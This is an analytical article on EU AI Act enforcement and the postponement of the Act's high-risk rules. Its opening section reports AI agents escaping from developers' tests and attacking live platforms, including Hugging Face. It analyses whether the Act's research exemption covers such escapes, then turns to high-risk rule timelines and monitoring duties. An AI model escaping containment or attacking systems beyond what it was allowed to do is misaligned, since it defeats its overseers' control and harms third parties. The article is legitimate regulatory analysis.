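Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25, as published by the Future of Life Institute, applies the same exclusion to product-oriented testing, so a company cannot lose the exemption merely because it hopes to sell the model later. The European Commission's guidance also treats research, development and prototyping before release as outside the Act.

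The definition of a general-purpose model is another obstacle because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, as quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* page. A developer could therefore argue that an unreleased model is not yet legally a general-purpose model and that the Article 55 duties do not apply to it.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In Scannell's view, the law was not written with agents escaping from tests in mind, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

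#### The Commission's case

The Commission accepts part of this. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. The platform operates globally, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an event to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

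The comparison is a good argument for regulating tests, but it does not show that the Act already regulates them. Under the Act's definitions, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face. A provider puts an AI system "into service" by supplying it, or using it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose, and nobody intended this attack. Neither definition mentions effects on the EU market.

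The Commission could instead rely on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes real-world testing from the exemption. An agent that attacks a live platform has clearly left the simulation. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a provider's temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, conducted outside a laboratory to gather reliable data. An accidental escape does not fit this definition well.

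Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's outputs. This could cover an unreleased model that a developer's staff use in their everyday work. But Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as exempting the period before any deployment, internal or external. Its argument would therefore help the Commission only if the agents were doing real work for the companies, but the reports describe tests.

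The Commission's best argument seems to be that several provisions on models with systemic risk imply that providers have duties before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The duty to notify the Commission of such a model can arise during training. Under Recital 97, these models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, commits developers to managing systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release.

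A defender of the narrower reading could reply that these provisions describe what a provider must have done by the time it releases a model. On that view, they create no duties for a model that never reaches the market, and neither a recital nor a voluntary code can override Article 2(8). This reply is persuasive if the developer abandons the model after testing. It is weaker if the developer later sells it, because the provider must then have assessed the risks that arose during development, and an escape is important evidence of such a risk.

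#### What the dispute means for OpenAI and Anthropic

Much depends on which models were involved and when they were released. The exemption does not cover tests of a model that was already on the EU market. If a model was released after the incident, the Commission can examine whether the provider considered the escape in its risk assessment. The Commission would have to rely entirely on its broad reading only if a model was never released, and it could well lose on the current wording. According to etailment, the Commission did not comment when journalists asked about specific model versions and their availability in the EU.

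Timing is also a difficulty, because the OpenAI incident happened in mid-July and Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions on 30 July, before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August. A penalty for a breach that had ended by then would face the objection about retroactive punishment discussed in the previous section. The Commission would be safer focusing on inadequate security or risk assessments that continued after that date. Its November questions about how the companies have changed their practices are consistent with this approach.

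The Commission can probably insist on answers even if it could not fine the companies for the incidents themselves. Both companies also have released models covered by Article 55, and how a company contains a model during tests is relevant to whether its security is adequate in general. A provider could still object that some questions concern only exempt activity, and the Court of Justice might eventually have to rule on that objection.

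The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it would leave the most capable models outside EU supervision during the months when their developers know least about them. A developer could also keep a dangerous model in testing indefinitely without having to report incidents involving it to the AI Office. If the courts adopt this reading, only the EU legislature could fully close the gap.

### Calls for tougher enforcement

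Some news reports, including those by Constantin and Punto Informatico, say the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. This is accurate in the everyday sense, but the Commission can request information before it opens the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November and Mätzler's analysis of 2 December both describe requests for information and no later step. The Commission could be conducting an evaluation without the public knowing, since the rules on evaluations do not require it to announce one.

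This record fits the Commission's stated preference for dialogue. In late July, an official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Office took roughly that approach with OpenAI and Anthropic, first accepting voluntary documents, then sending formal requests when these proved insufficient.

Campaigners want the AI Office to go further. Before its powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

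In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other researchers. According to Uuk, they asked for full enforcement of the AI Act and the Code of Practice, and for the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step available, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

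The signatories also argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, such as how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in evaluations. This seems the more urgent of the two demands, because penalties have little effect on incidents that the AI Office never learns about, and the scientific panel had just warned that there might be many such incidents. The signatories also asked the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

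An evaluation would be the natural next step. To evaluate compliance, the Commission must first find the answers to its formal requests insufficient. Shortcomings in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered would not meet that condition. The Commission could act sooner by using its separate power to investigate systemic risks.

Staffing may also slow the AI Office down. According to Soares, its regulation and compliance team had 34 people in July, or about one for each company that received a request. The 38 people in its safety team can presumably help. The 38 extra posts planned for the office still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The governments represented in the European Council help to set that budget, although the Council does not decide individual AI Act cases.

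The EU also faces political pressure not to fine American companies. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Fining OpenAI or Anthropic could well provoke a similar reaction.

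## Why did the EU postpone its rules for high-risk systems?

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards, official guidance and national authorities needed to make them work were running late. The original AI Act would have applied the main requirements to systems in Annex III, such as recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026, and to systems covered by Annex I, such as AI in medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the Annex III date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I date by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

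The preparations were late, and the European Commission was partly responsible. Postponing the rules was not the only possible response.

### What was late

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) by the European Parliament's research service. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too.

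The August deadline was unrealistic. CEN and CENELEC had already said in April that the work would probably finish in 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The original deadline was also ambitious, since the Commission had allowed less than two years and a European standard takes six on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

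In 2024, soon after the Act's adoption, the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, noted that work on the standards was going more slowly than expected. Participants often struggled to agree on which new standards the Act required and what each should cover. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the most important standards, as announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

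The Commission was also late with its guidance. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but it did not open a consultation on a draft until 19 May. Companies needed these guidelines because it is not always obvious whether a system is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Under the draft, this software is a safety component even if its provider describes it purely as an efficiency tool, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

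The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which launched the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists twelve sets of guidance still in preparation, including the draft guidelines and guidance on serious incidents and post-market monitoring.

Member states were also late in designating the authorities that supervise high-risk systems and the notified bodies (independent organisations that check certain products before sale). The Act's chapter on governance had applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still reporting delays in November. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* describes the problem in May 2026 as affecting "a number of Member States". The Commission's explanatory memorandum gives no count, so it is hard to judge how widespread the problem was.

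### Why a missing standard makes compliance harder

The AI Act mostly describes results and leaves the method open. For example, it requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the provider of a recruitment tool also needs to know how to measure accuracy, which groups of applicants to test, and what error rate is too high. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that standards are meant to turn the Act's broad outcomes into a clear list of steps (*EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*).

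A harmonised standard also has a legal effect. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the rules it covers (the "presumption of conformity"), and an authority that disagrees must show why. Without a standard, the provider has to choose its own method and document its reasons, with no assurance that the authority will agree.

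Providers of some biometric systems may check the systems themselves if they have applied harmonised standards. If no such standards or equivalent specifications exist, a notified body must do the check. The designation of notified bodies was also late, so a provider could have had no standard to follow and nobody to certify its system.

Standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied with the rules without them, but this is easier for a large company with its own lawyers and testing teams than for a start-up. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel call harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance in *European AI Standards* (2025). They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, and paid particular attention to how smaller companies were coping.

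Companies that built their own testing processes for August 2026 also risked having to rebuild them when the standard appeared a few months later.

### The Commission's conditional start date

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the support tools being ready. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that the tools were available, and to Annex I systems 12 months after that decision.

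The proposal also required the Annex III rules to begin by 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules by 2 August 2028, even if the tools were not ready or the Commission had not adopted a decision. The table shows when the rules would begin under some hypothetical decision dates.

| Date of the Commission's decision (invented) | Annex III rules begin | Annex I rules begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
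| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 (latest date) |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 (latest date) |

A decision after 2 June 2027 would therefore have made no difference for Annex III, and one after 2 August 2027 would have made no difference at all.

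This mechanism was attractive because it linked the start of the duties to the reason for delaying them. If the standards had arrived quickly, the Act would have protected people affected by high-risk systems sooner.

But companies would have had as little as six months' notice of the date. They also could not easily have predicted the Commission's decision, because the test was vague. The support tools "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules the Commission adopts itself) and Commission guidelines. The Commission might have decided that guidelines were enough, or waited for every standard.

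The mechanism could also have given companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly if they wanted the rules to start later. The latest possible start dates would have limited how much they could gain.

### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

The European Parliament and the Council dropped the conditional mechanism and made the Commission's latest dates the only dates. According to Mondaq's article on the deal, both had largely settled on this calendar in the negotiating positions they adopted in March 2026.

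The preamble to the final regulation stresses legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays, but it does not directly explain the change. It also tells the Commission to have the support measures in place "in due time". Fixed dates fit these aims better because companies and authorities can plan for them without waiting for a Commission decision.

The fixed date removed the chance of an earlier start, but in hindsight this was probably a small loss. If the Commission had declared the tools ready in early December 2026, the Annex III rules would have begun in June 2027, about six months before the fixed date. The Commission would have struggled to justify that when only one of the standards was finished.

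A different weakness of fixed dates is that the rules will now start even if the standards are still missing. Unless the legislature acts again, companies will then have to comply without the standards, which is the situation the delay was supposed to prevent.

### From proposal to law

Parliament and the Council had to agree on the new dates before 2 August 2026, or the original rules for Annex III would have begun to apply. The negotiations nearly failed over how the Act should treat AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

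The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, on top of each product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only when the EU writes them into the sector's own legislation. A group of member states led by Germany wanted to move the Section A products into Section B, with support from industrial federations and some members of Parliament. According to Mondaq, this dispute broke up the negotiating session of 28 April.

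The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May after a nine-hour session. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dates the agreement to 6 May, presumably because the session began that evening. The deal moved only machinery to Section B. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including ones on monitoring and incident reporting, into the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

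The advocates of deeper reform also won some smaller changes. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that companies do not have to meet overlapping requirements of the AI Act. The final text narrows what counts as a safety function, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only improves convenience or performance does not count, though it can still be high-risk if its failure would endanger people or property.

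The remaining steps went quickly:

- 13 May 2026: the member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal.
- 16 June: Parliament voted for the text.
- 29 June: the Council adopted it.
- 8 July: the presidents of both institutions signed it.
- 24 July: the EU published it in the Official Journal.
- 27 July: it entered into force.

The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but that date does not match the votes recorded in the regulation.

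An EU law normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which for the postponement would have been 13 August. The original high-risk rules would have applied for 11 days by then. To avoid this, the legislature shortened the period to three days "as a matter of urgency".

Parliament and the Council did not simply loosen the Commission's proposal. They brought back some duties that it would have removed or weakened:

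- Providers must still register a system in the EU's public database if it has an Annex III use but they consider it exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission had wanted to drop this duty.
- Companies may use sensitive personal data to detect bias only where "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed a looser test.
- Companies must still take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although they no longer have to guarantee a particular level. The Commission had wanted to leave this to encouragement from governments.

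### What the EU did not postpone

The delay covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act. Most of the Act's other rules kept their dates:

- The dates for general-purpose models, including the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers, did not change.
- The bans on certain harmful practices have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These took effect on 2 December 2026.
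- Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains.

The EU slightly postponed one transparency rule. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027.

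The Omnibus also gave member states until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under an authority's supervision.

### The case for the delay

The Commission proposed the delay so that standards, specifications and guidelines would be in place before the rules applied. It argued that this changed the timing of the rules but not their substance. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told reporters in November 2025 that the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

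The Commission also cited its consultations, which drew 718 responses in spring 2025, 513 in the autumn, and 106 from small and medium-sized companies in a separate exercise. It concluded that the feedback "converged" on simpler application of some digital rules. But the consultations covered a wider package of digital laws, so the totals do not show how many respondents wanted to delay the AI Act.

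Governments and companies doubted that they would be ready. The EU fast-tracked the law because of these concerns, according to Pala (2026) in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. Banks, which use AI for credit scoring, were among those that welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

The lack of national authorities is arguably a better reason for delay than the lack of standards. A company without standards can still design its own tests, but a provider in a country without a designated authority could have had a legal duty to report a serious incident and nobody to report it to. Unenforced rules also put careful companies at a disadvantage, since their competitors can ignore the rules without penalty.

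### The case against it

The delay leaves people without the Act's protection for longer. If a biased recruitment tool rejects an applicant in early 2027, the tool will not have had to meet the requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy that would otherwise have applied. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still protect the applicant, but they do not require the provider to test the tool in the same way before selling it.

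The Commission's memorandum states that the proposal is not expected to change the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the range of regulated systems and the requirements stay the same. This is unconvincing because a protection that starts 16 months later has less impact during those months, even if its wording is identical. The transitional exemption prolongs the effect, since it will now also cover systems that companies release during the delay.

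Critics can also object that the Commission asked for a postponement because of a problem it had partly caused. CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards, but the Commission writes the guidelines and can adopt common specifications when standards are late. The final preamble lists the "delayed availability" of standards, common specifications and guidelines among the reasons for postponement.

The EU could instead have kept the August 2026 date and delayed only enforcement, as it had done for general-purpose models. Companies would then have had to start gaining experience with the rules, and regulators could have learned from it.

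This would have worked less well for high-risk systems, because a provider must declare that its system meets the requirements before selling it. Without a standard, a cautious company might have kept its product off the EU market even if no authority could fine it. The option looks more attractive for duties that begin after release, such as monitoring and incident reporting, because a company can start with an imperfect method and improve it later.

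A shorter delay would have put more pressure on the standards bodies and governments, but it could easily have led to a second postponement. Some delay seems justified for the requirements that depend on technical standards, but the case for delaying the rest of the chapter is weaker.

### What the postponement saves

The Commission estimated that the whole proposal could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. This estimate covers the delay together with other measures, such as simpler documentation for smaller companies and changes to registration. Parliament and the Council later partly reversed the registration changes, so the estimate does not apply to the law that the EU eventually adopted.

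The Commission called these numbers "initial estimates". A staff working document supporting the proposal drew on existing data, consultations and written feedback, and in many cases on the impact assessment for the original Act. The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

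That claim is hard to accept for the start dates. Lawmakers could choose among a fixed date, a conditional date, a shorter delay and a period without fines, and Parliament and the Council chose a different option from the Commission's. An assessment could have compared each option's cost to companies with the harm people might suffer in the meantime.

Much of the saving from a delay is also temporary. A provider that has to set up a quality management system will pay for it in 2027 instead of 2026. The lasting savings come from work that companies no longer have to duplicate and from systems that remain exempt because they reached the market before the new date. Those exemptions leave the people affected by the systems with less protection.

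The EU will also have some extra expenses. The Commission wanted 53 staff for the AI Office's new tasks and planned to move 15 of them from elsewhere, which probably explains why AP later reported an expansion of 38.

### Did pressure from the United States shape the delay?

The evidence for American influence is limited. TRT World, citing other media, reported that large US and European technology companies had lobbied the EU to ease its rules since the Act's adoption, and that Washington had raised concerns about cross-border innovation and AI training. This shows that the US government wanted changes, but not that the Commission proposed the delay for that reason.

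When Virkkunen said the EU was not backing down, she was denying a retreat under pressure from any source. Her denial is weak evidence on its own, since the Commission would hardly have admitted to giving in to a foreign government. The history of the standards is better evidence. Lobbying from Washington cannot explain why the work was already slow in 2024, or why CEN and CENELEC had missed their first deadline seven months before the Commission proposed the delay.

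The EU's choice of which rules to postpone also suggests that American pressure was not decisive. The leading US developers have most to fear from the duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office's power to fine them, and the EU kept both on schedule. The high-risk rules affect many American companies, but also European banks, employers and manufacturers, and the group of member states led by Germany pushed hardest for deeper changes.

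President Trump made his threat over the Google fine in July 2026, after Parliament and the Council had both approved the delay, so it cannot have influenced their votes.

American pressure could still have had a smaller effect. The missing standards explain why the EU needed to do something, but not why it chose a long delay over common specifications or a period without fines. Trade tensions may have made the Commission more willing to offer companies relief. On the available evidence, the lack of preparation seems to be the main cause, and American pressure a plausible contributing factor.

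### Could the EU postpone the rules again?

The EU could legally delay the rules a second time. The Commission cannot change the dates on its own, but it could propose another amendment, and Parliament and the Council could adopt it as they did in 2026.

Even under heavy time pressure, the Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose another delay by late March 2027 to stop the Annex III rules from applying on 2 December 2027, and by late November 2027 to stop the Annex I rules from applying in August 2028.

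Much depends on the standards. CEN and CENELEC have finished one, EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal. This was almost three and a half years after the Commission's request.

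Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The quality management system must include procedures for post-market monitoring and for reporting serious incidents. The presumption does not cover the requirements on the AI system itself, such as accuracy or human oversight.

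The other standards were still in development in October 2026. In May, Mondaq had reported that the full set was not expected before late 2026, which now looks optimistic. Companies also need time to apply a standard once it exists. The Commission's original proposal allowed six months for Annex III systems, so the remaining standards would need to be ready by early June 2027 to give companies that much time.

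The standards bodies' way of working has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's office announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because harmonised standards largely determine what companies do in practice, although no elected body votes on them.

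The Commission has also proposed a general reform of standard-setting to cut the average time from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times, the reform would set clearer deadlines, let companies use unfinished standards to support their compliance and clarify when the Commission can adopt common specifications. Parliament and the Council still have to approve it, so it may come too late for the December 2027 date. The AI Act already lets the Commission adopt common specifications for high-risk AI, which may be the more practical fallback.

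A shortage of notified bodies is a further risk for Annex I systems. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices are allowed, under certain conditions, to assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission expires in late January 2028, about six months before the Annex I rules apply. If too few bodies have obtained a full designation by then, manufacturers could have to wait for assessment.

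A second general delay would be politically awkward, since Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates to provide certainty, and companies that prepared on time would have to wait again. If work on the standards slips further, a narrower postponement, limited to the requirements that still lack standards, seems more likely. Monitoring could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the Commission publishes its guidance on post-market monitoring plans only at the September 2027 deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have just three months to use it.

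## Does the postponement also delay monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems?

The postponement very probably delays monitoring and incident reporting too. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not expressly postpone Article 72 on post-market monitoring or Article 73 on serious incidents, but providers will apparently have no duties under either article before 2 December 2027.

The doubt comes from where the AI Act places its articles on monitoring (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Article 113 to postpone "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3", which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and Article 113 gives them no date of their own, so they follow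 the general application date of 2 August 2026. But both bind only providers of "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which defines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1.

### The case that the duties already apply

The legislature listed the provisions it wanted to postpone, and Articles 72 and 73 are not among them. According to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, the Omnibus leaves the general application date unchanged except for provisions with specific dates.

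The old wording of Article 113 strengthens this argument. It delayed the classification rule for AI in regulated products, "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", until August 2027, and that phrase covered obligations beyond Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented AI Act including monitoring requirements for Article 6(1) "high-risk AI systems"*, a tracker entry on the original Act, accordingly dated monitoring and incident reporting for these systems from August 2027. The Omnibus replaced the phrase with a list of three sections, so a lawyer could argue that the legislature knew how to postpone related duties elsewhere in the Act and chose not to do so in the Omnibus.

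The Omnibus also treats some systems as high-risk before Article 6 applies. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect bias. According to the preamble, it should apply early so that they can prepare for the later requirements. If no system could be high-risk before December 2027, these providers could not use that permission until then. On this view, a company can already use Article 6 and Annex III to work out whether its system is high-risk.

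There is also a policy argument against delaying incident reporting. The missing technical standards make it hard for providers to prove that a system is accurate enough, but providers can report a death without them.

### The case that they are empty until December 2027

Until Article 6 applies, no rule makes a recruitment tool high-risk, so its provider is not a "provider of a high-risk AI system" and the monitoring and reporting duties do not bind it. The list in Annex III is not enough to classify the tool, because Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. Using the list without that exemption would cover more systems than the complete law does.

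Article 72 would also be hard to apply on its own. The monitoring it requires is meant to check whether a system still meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which are postponed. The monitoring plan belongs in technical documentation that the same section requires. Article 73 depends less on the rest of the Act, so the case for treating it as in effect is somewhat stronger.

Other dates in the Omnibus fit the later start. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, shortly before the Annex III rules begin but 13 months after August 2026. The Commission must also write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, this date avoids a legal gap and matches the start of the high-risk rules. If the two articles had applied since August 2026, the 2028 date would leave a two-year gap for machinery.

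Many member states were also not ready to receive reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published around the time the Omnibus became law, lists only a few that had notified the Commission of their contact point for the Act: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus three whose national decisions were not yet final. The legislature gave the lack of national authorities as a reason for the delay, so it probably did not want companies to send them reports in the meantime.

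### The Commission's answer

The closest thing to a direct answer is in slides that the Council of the European Union published and the Commission apparently wrote during the negotiations. They cover how the postponement would affect rules outside Chapter III, such as Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. According to the slides, Article 6 does not apply until Section 1 does, so no AI system counts as high-risk before then.

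Article 86 is in Chapter IX, like Articles 72 and 73, and the same reasoning applies to all three. The slides describe the conditional start date that Parliament and the Council later dropped, but this should not matter because the Commission's proposal postponed the same three sections as the final law.

Later statements are consistent with the slides. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, updated after the Omnibus, lists the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy as enforceable from 2 August 2026. It does not mention monitoring or incident reporting for high-risk systems. The Commission's questions and answers give 2 December 2027 as the start of "the obligations regarding high-risk systems listed in Annex III", with no exception for Chapter IX.

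None of these documents is binding, and none of them names Article 72 or 73. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Why the later date is the stronger reading

Even if Article 73 already applies, the transitional exemption in Article 111(2) seems to release every provider that Article 73 could bind. The exemption covers high-risk systems placed on the market "before the date of application of Chapter III". For their operators, a term that includes providers and deployers, "this Regulation" applies only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. For Annex III systems that date is 2 December 2027, so every one on sale today reached the market before it.

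The exemption would cover Articles 72 and 73 even if a court limited it to rules written specifically for high-risk systems, because both articles are such rules. A defender of the early date could argue for that limit, since reading "this Regulation" as the whole Act would free a high-risk chatbot from the transparency rules that already bind ordinary chatbots, which would be absurd. The preamble also lets exempt systems stay on sale "without any additional obligations, requirements or the need for additional certification".

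This explains how artificialintelligenceact.eu can list 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 73 even though probably no company has to report anything under it yet. The date is defensible for the article itself, but it could mislead readers about when companies must start reporting.

An authority that tried to fine a provider before December 2027 would have a weak case, since EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty. A company can reasonably plan around the later date. Starting to collect performance data before then would still be sensible, because a provider needs earlier results to tell whether a tool has become less accurate.

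### How the transitional exemption works

The cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

The original Act left it unclear whether the exemption covered individual units or the whole product line. Recital 39 of the Omnibus clarifies that it applies by "type and model". If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit on the EU market, or put it into service there, before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, regardless of when a customer buys them.

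The test is easier to apply to physical products, which have model numbers and stay the same for years, than to online software that the provider updates every week. The recital does not specify whether version 5 of a program is the same "model" as version 4, so the answer will probably depend on how much the design has changed.

#### What counts as a significant change?

Article 111 does not define a significant change in design, but the preamble to the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements before sale) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

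That definition is hard to apply to exempt systems. They never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so no change to them could have been planned in one. The useful part of the test is therefore whether the change affects compliance. A new method of ranking applicants might well affect it, while a new colour scheme does not.

Recital 39 first makes the exemption last as long as the design "remains unchanged" but then treats only a "significant change" as ending it. The article requires a significant change, and a recital cannot override it, so small updates should not end the exemption. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

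#### Systems for public authorities

For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A set of answers from the European Commission, compiled before the Omnibus, gives 31 December 2030, but that date applies to the EU's large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X of the Act, such as its border and visa databases.

The wording is unclear about products sold to both private and public customers. A provider might design a recruitment tool for private employers but also sell it to a city council. The provider could argue that the tool was not "intended" for public authorities, but this would be difficult if it had advertised the tool to them.

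### Three recruitment tools

The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the hypothetical cases below all concern such a tool, which its provider sells only to private employers.

A tool first sold in November 2027 and never changed is exempt. The provider can sell the same version to new customers in 2029 or 2035 without a monitoring plan. If an employer discovers in 2029 that the tool has been rejecting women over 50, the provider does not have to report this under Article 73. The employer, as the deployer, is also exempt.

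Suppose the provider redesigns the same tool in 2028, replacing keyword matching with a language model that questions applicants and ranks their answers. This is almost certainly a significant change. Article 111 gives no extra time after a redesign, so the provider must complete a conformity assessment and a monitoring plan before releasing the new version. It must also report serious incidents involving the redesigned tool.

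Retraining the tool on more recent applications would be harder to classify. The program might look the same to its users but reject different people. Retraining could count as a significant change if it affects accuracy or bias enough to put compliance in doubt, but a provider could reasonably argue that the design is the same.

An employer that keeps the old version would probably remain exempt, since the design of its tool has not changed. The provider would then have to monitor the tool for only some of its customers.

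The exemption does not apply to a system first sold in January 2028. The provider needs a monitoring plan before the first sale, and both the monitoring and reporting duties begin with that sale.

A tool sold in November 2027 could be as risky as one sold in January 2028, and an applicant could not tell which one an employer used. Because a single lawful sale is enough, providers have a strong incentive to release new products shortly before the cut-off.

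### Do exempt systems ever owe monitoring or incident reports?

The provider of an exempt system used only by private organisations may never have to monitor it or report incidents. The exemption has no end date, and neither Article 72 nor Article 73 contains a special rule for older systems.

The EU made a different choice for medical devices. When it introduced stricter rules in 2017, it let manufacturers keep selling certain older devices for a transitional period, but Article 120 of the Medical Devices Regulation applied the new rules on post-market surveillance and incident reporting to those devices. The AI Act could have done the same. The usual reason for exempting existing products is the cost of rebuilding them, which is a weak justification here because a manufacturer does not have to redesign a product to monitor it or report an injury.

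Many recruitment tools will lose the exemption fairly quickly, since software companies often redesign their products. But the rule gives providers a reason to put off improvements. A company that finds serious bias in an exempt tool might need to redesign it to remove the bias, and would then have to comply with the full high-risk rules. If it leaves the tool alone, it keeps the exemption, though it could face claims under discrimination law.

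Exempt systems remain subject to the Act's bans on harmful practices. If a tool runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's provider may also have to report a serious incident under Article 55, whether or not the tool is exempt.

### How the Omnibus changed the duties themselves

#### A voluntary template for monitoring plans

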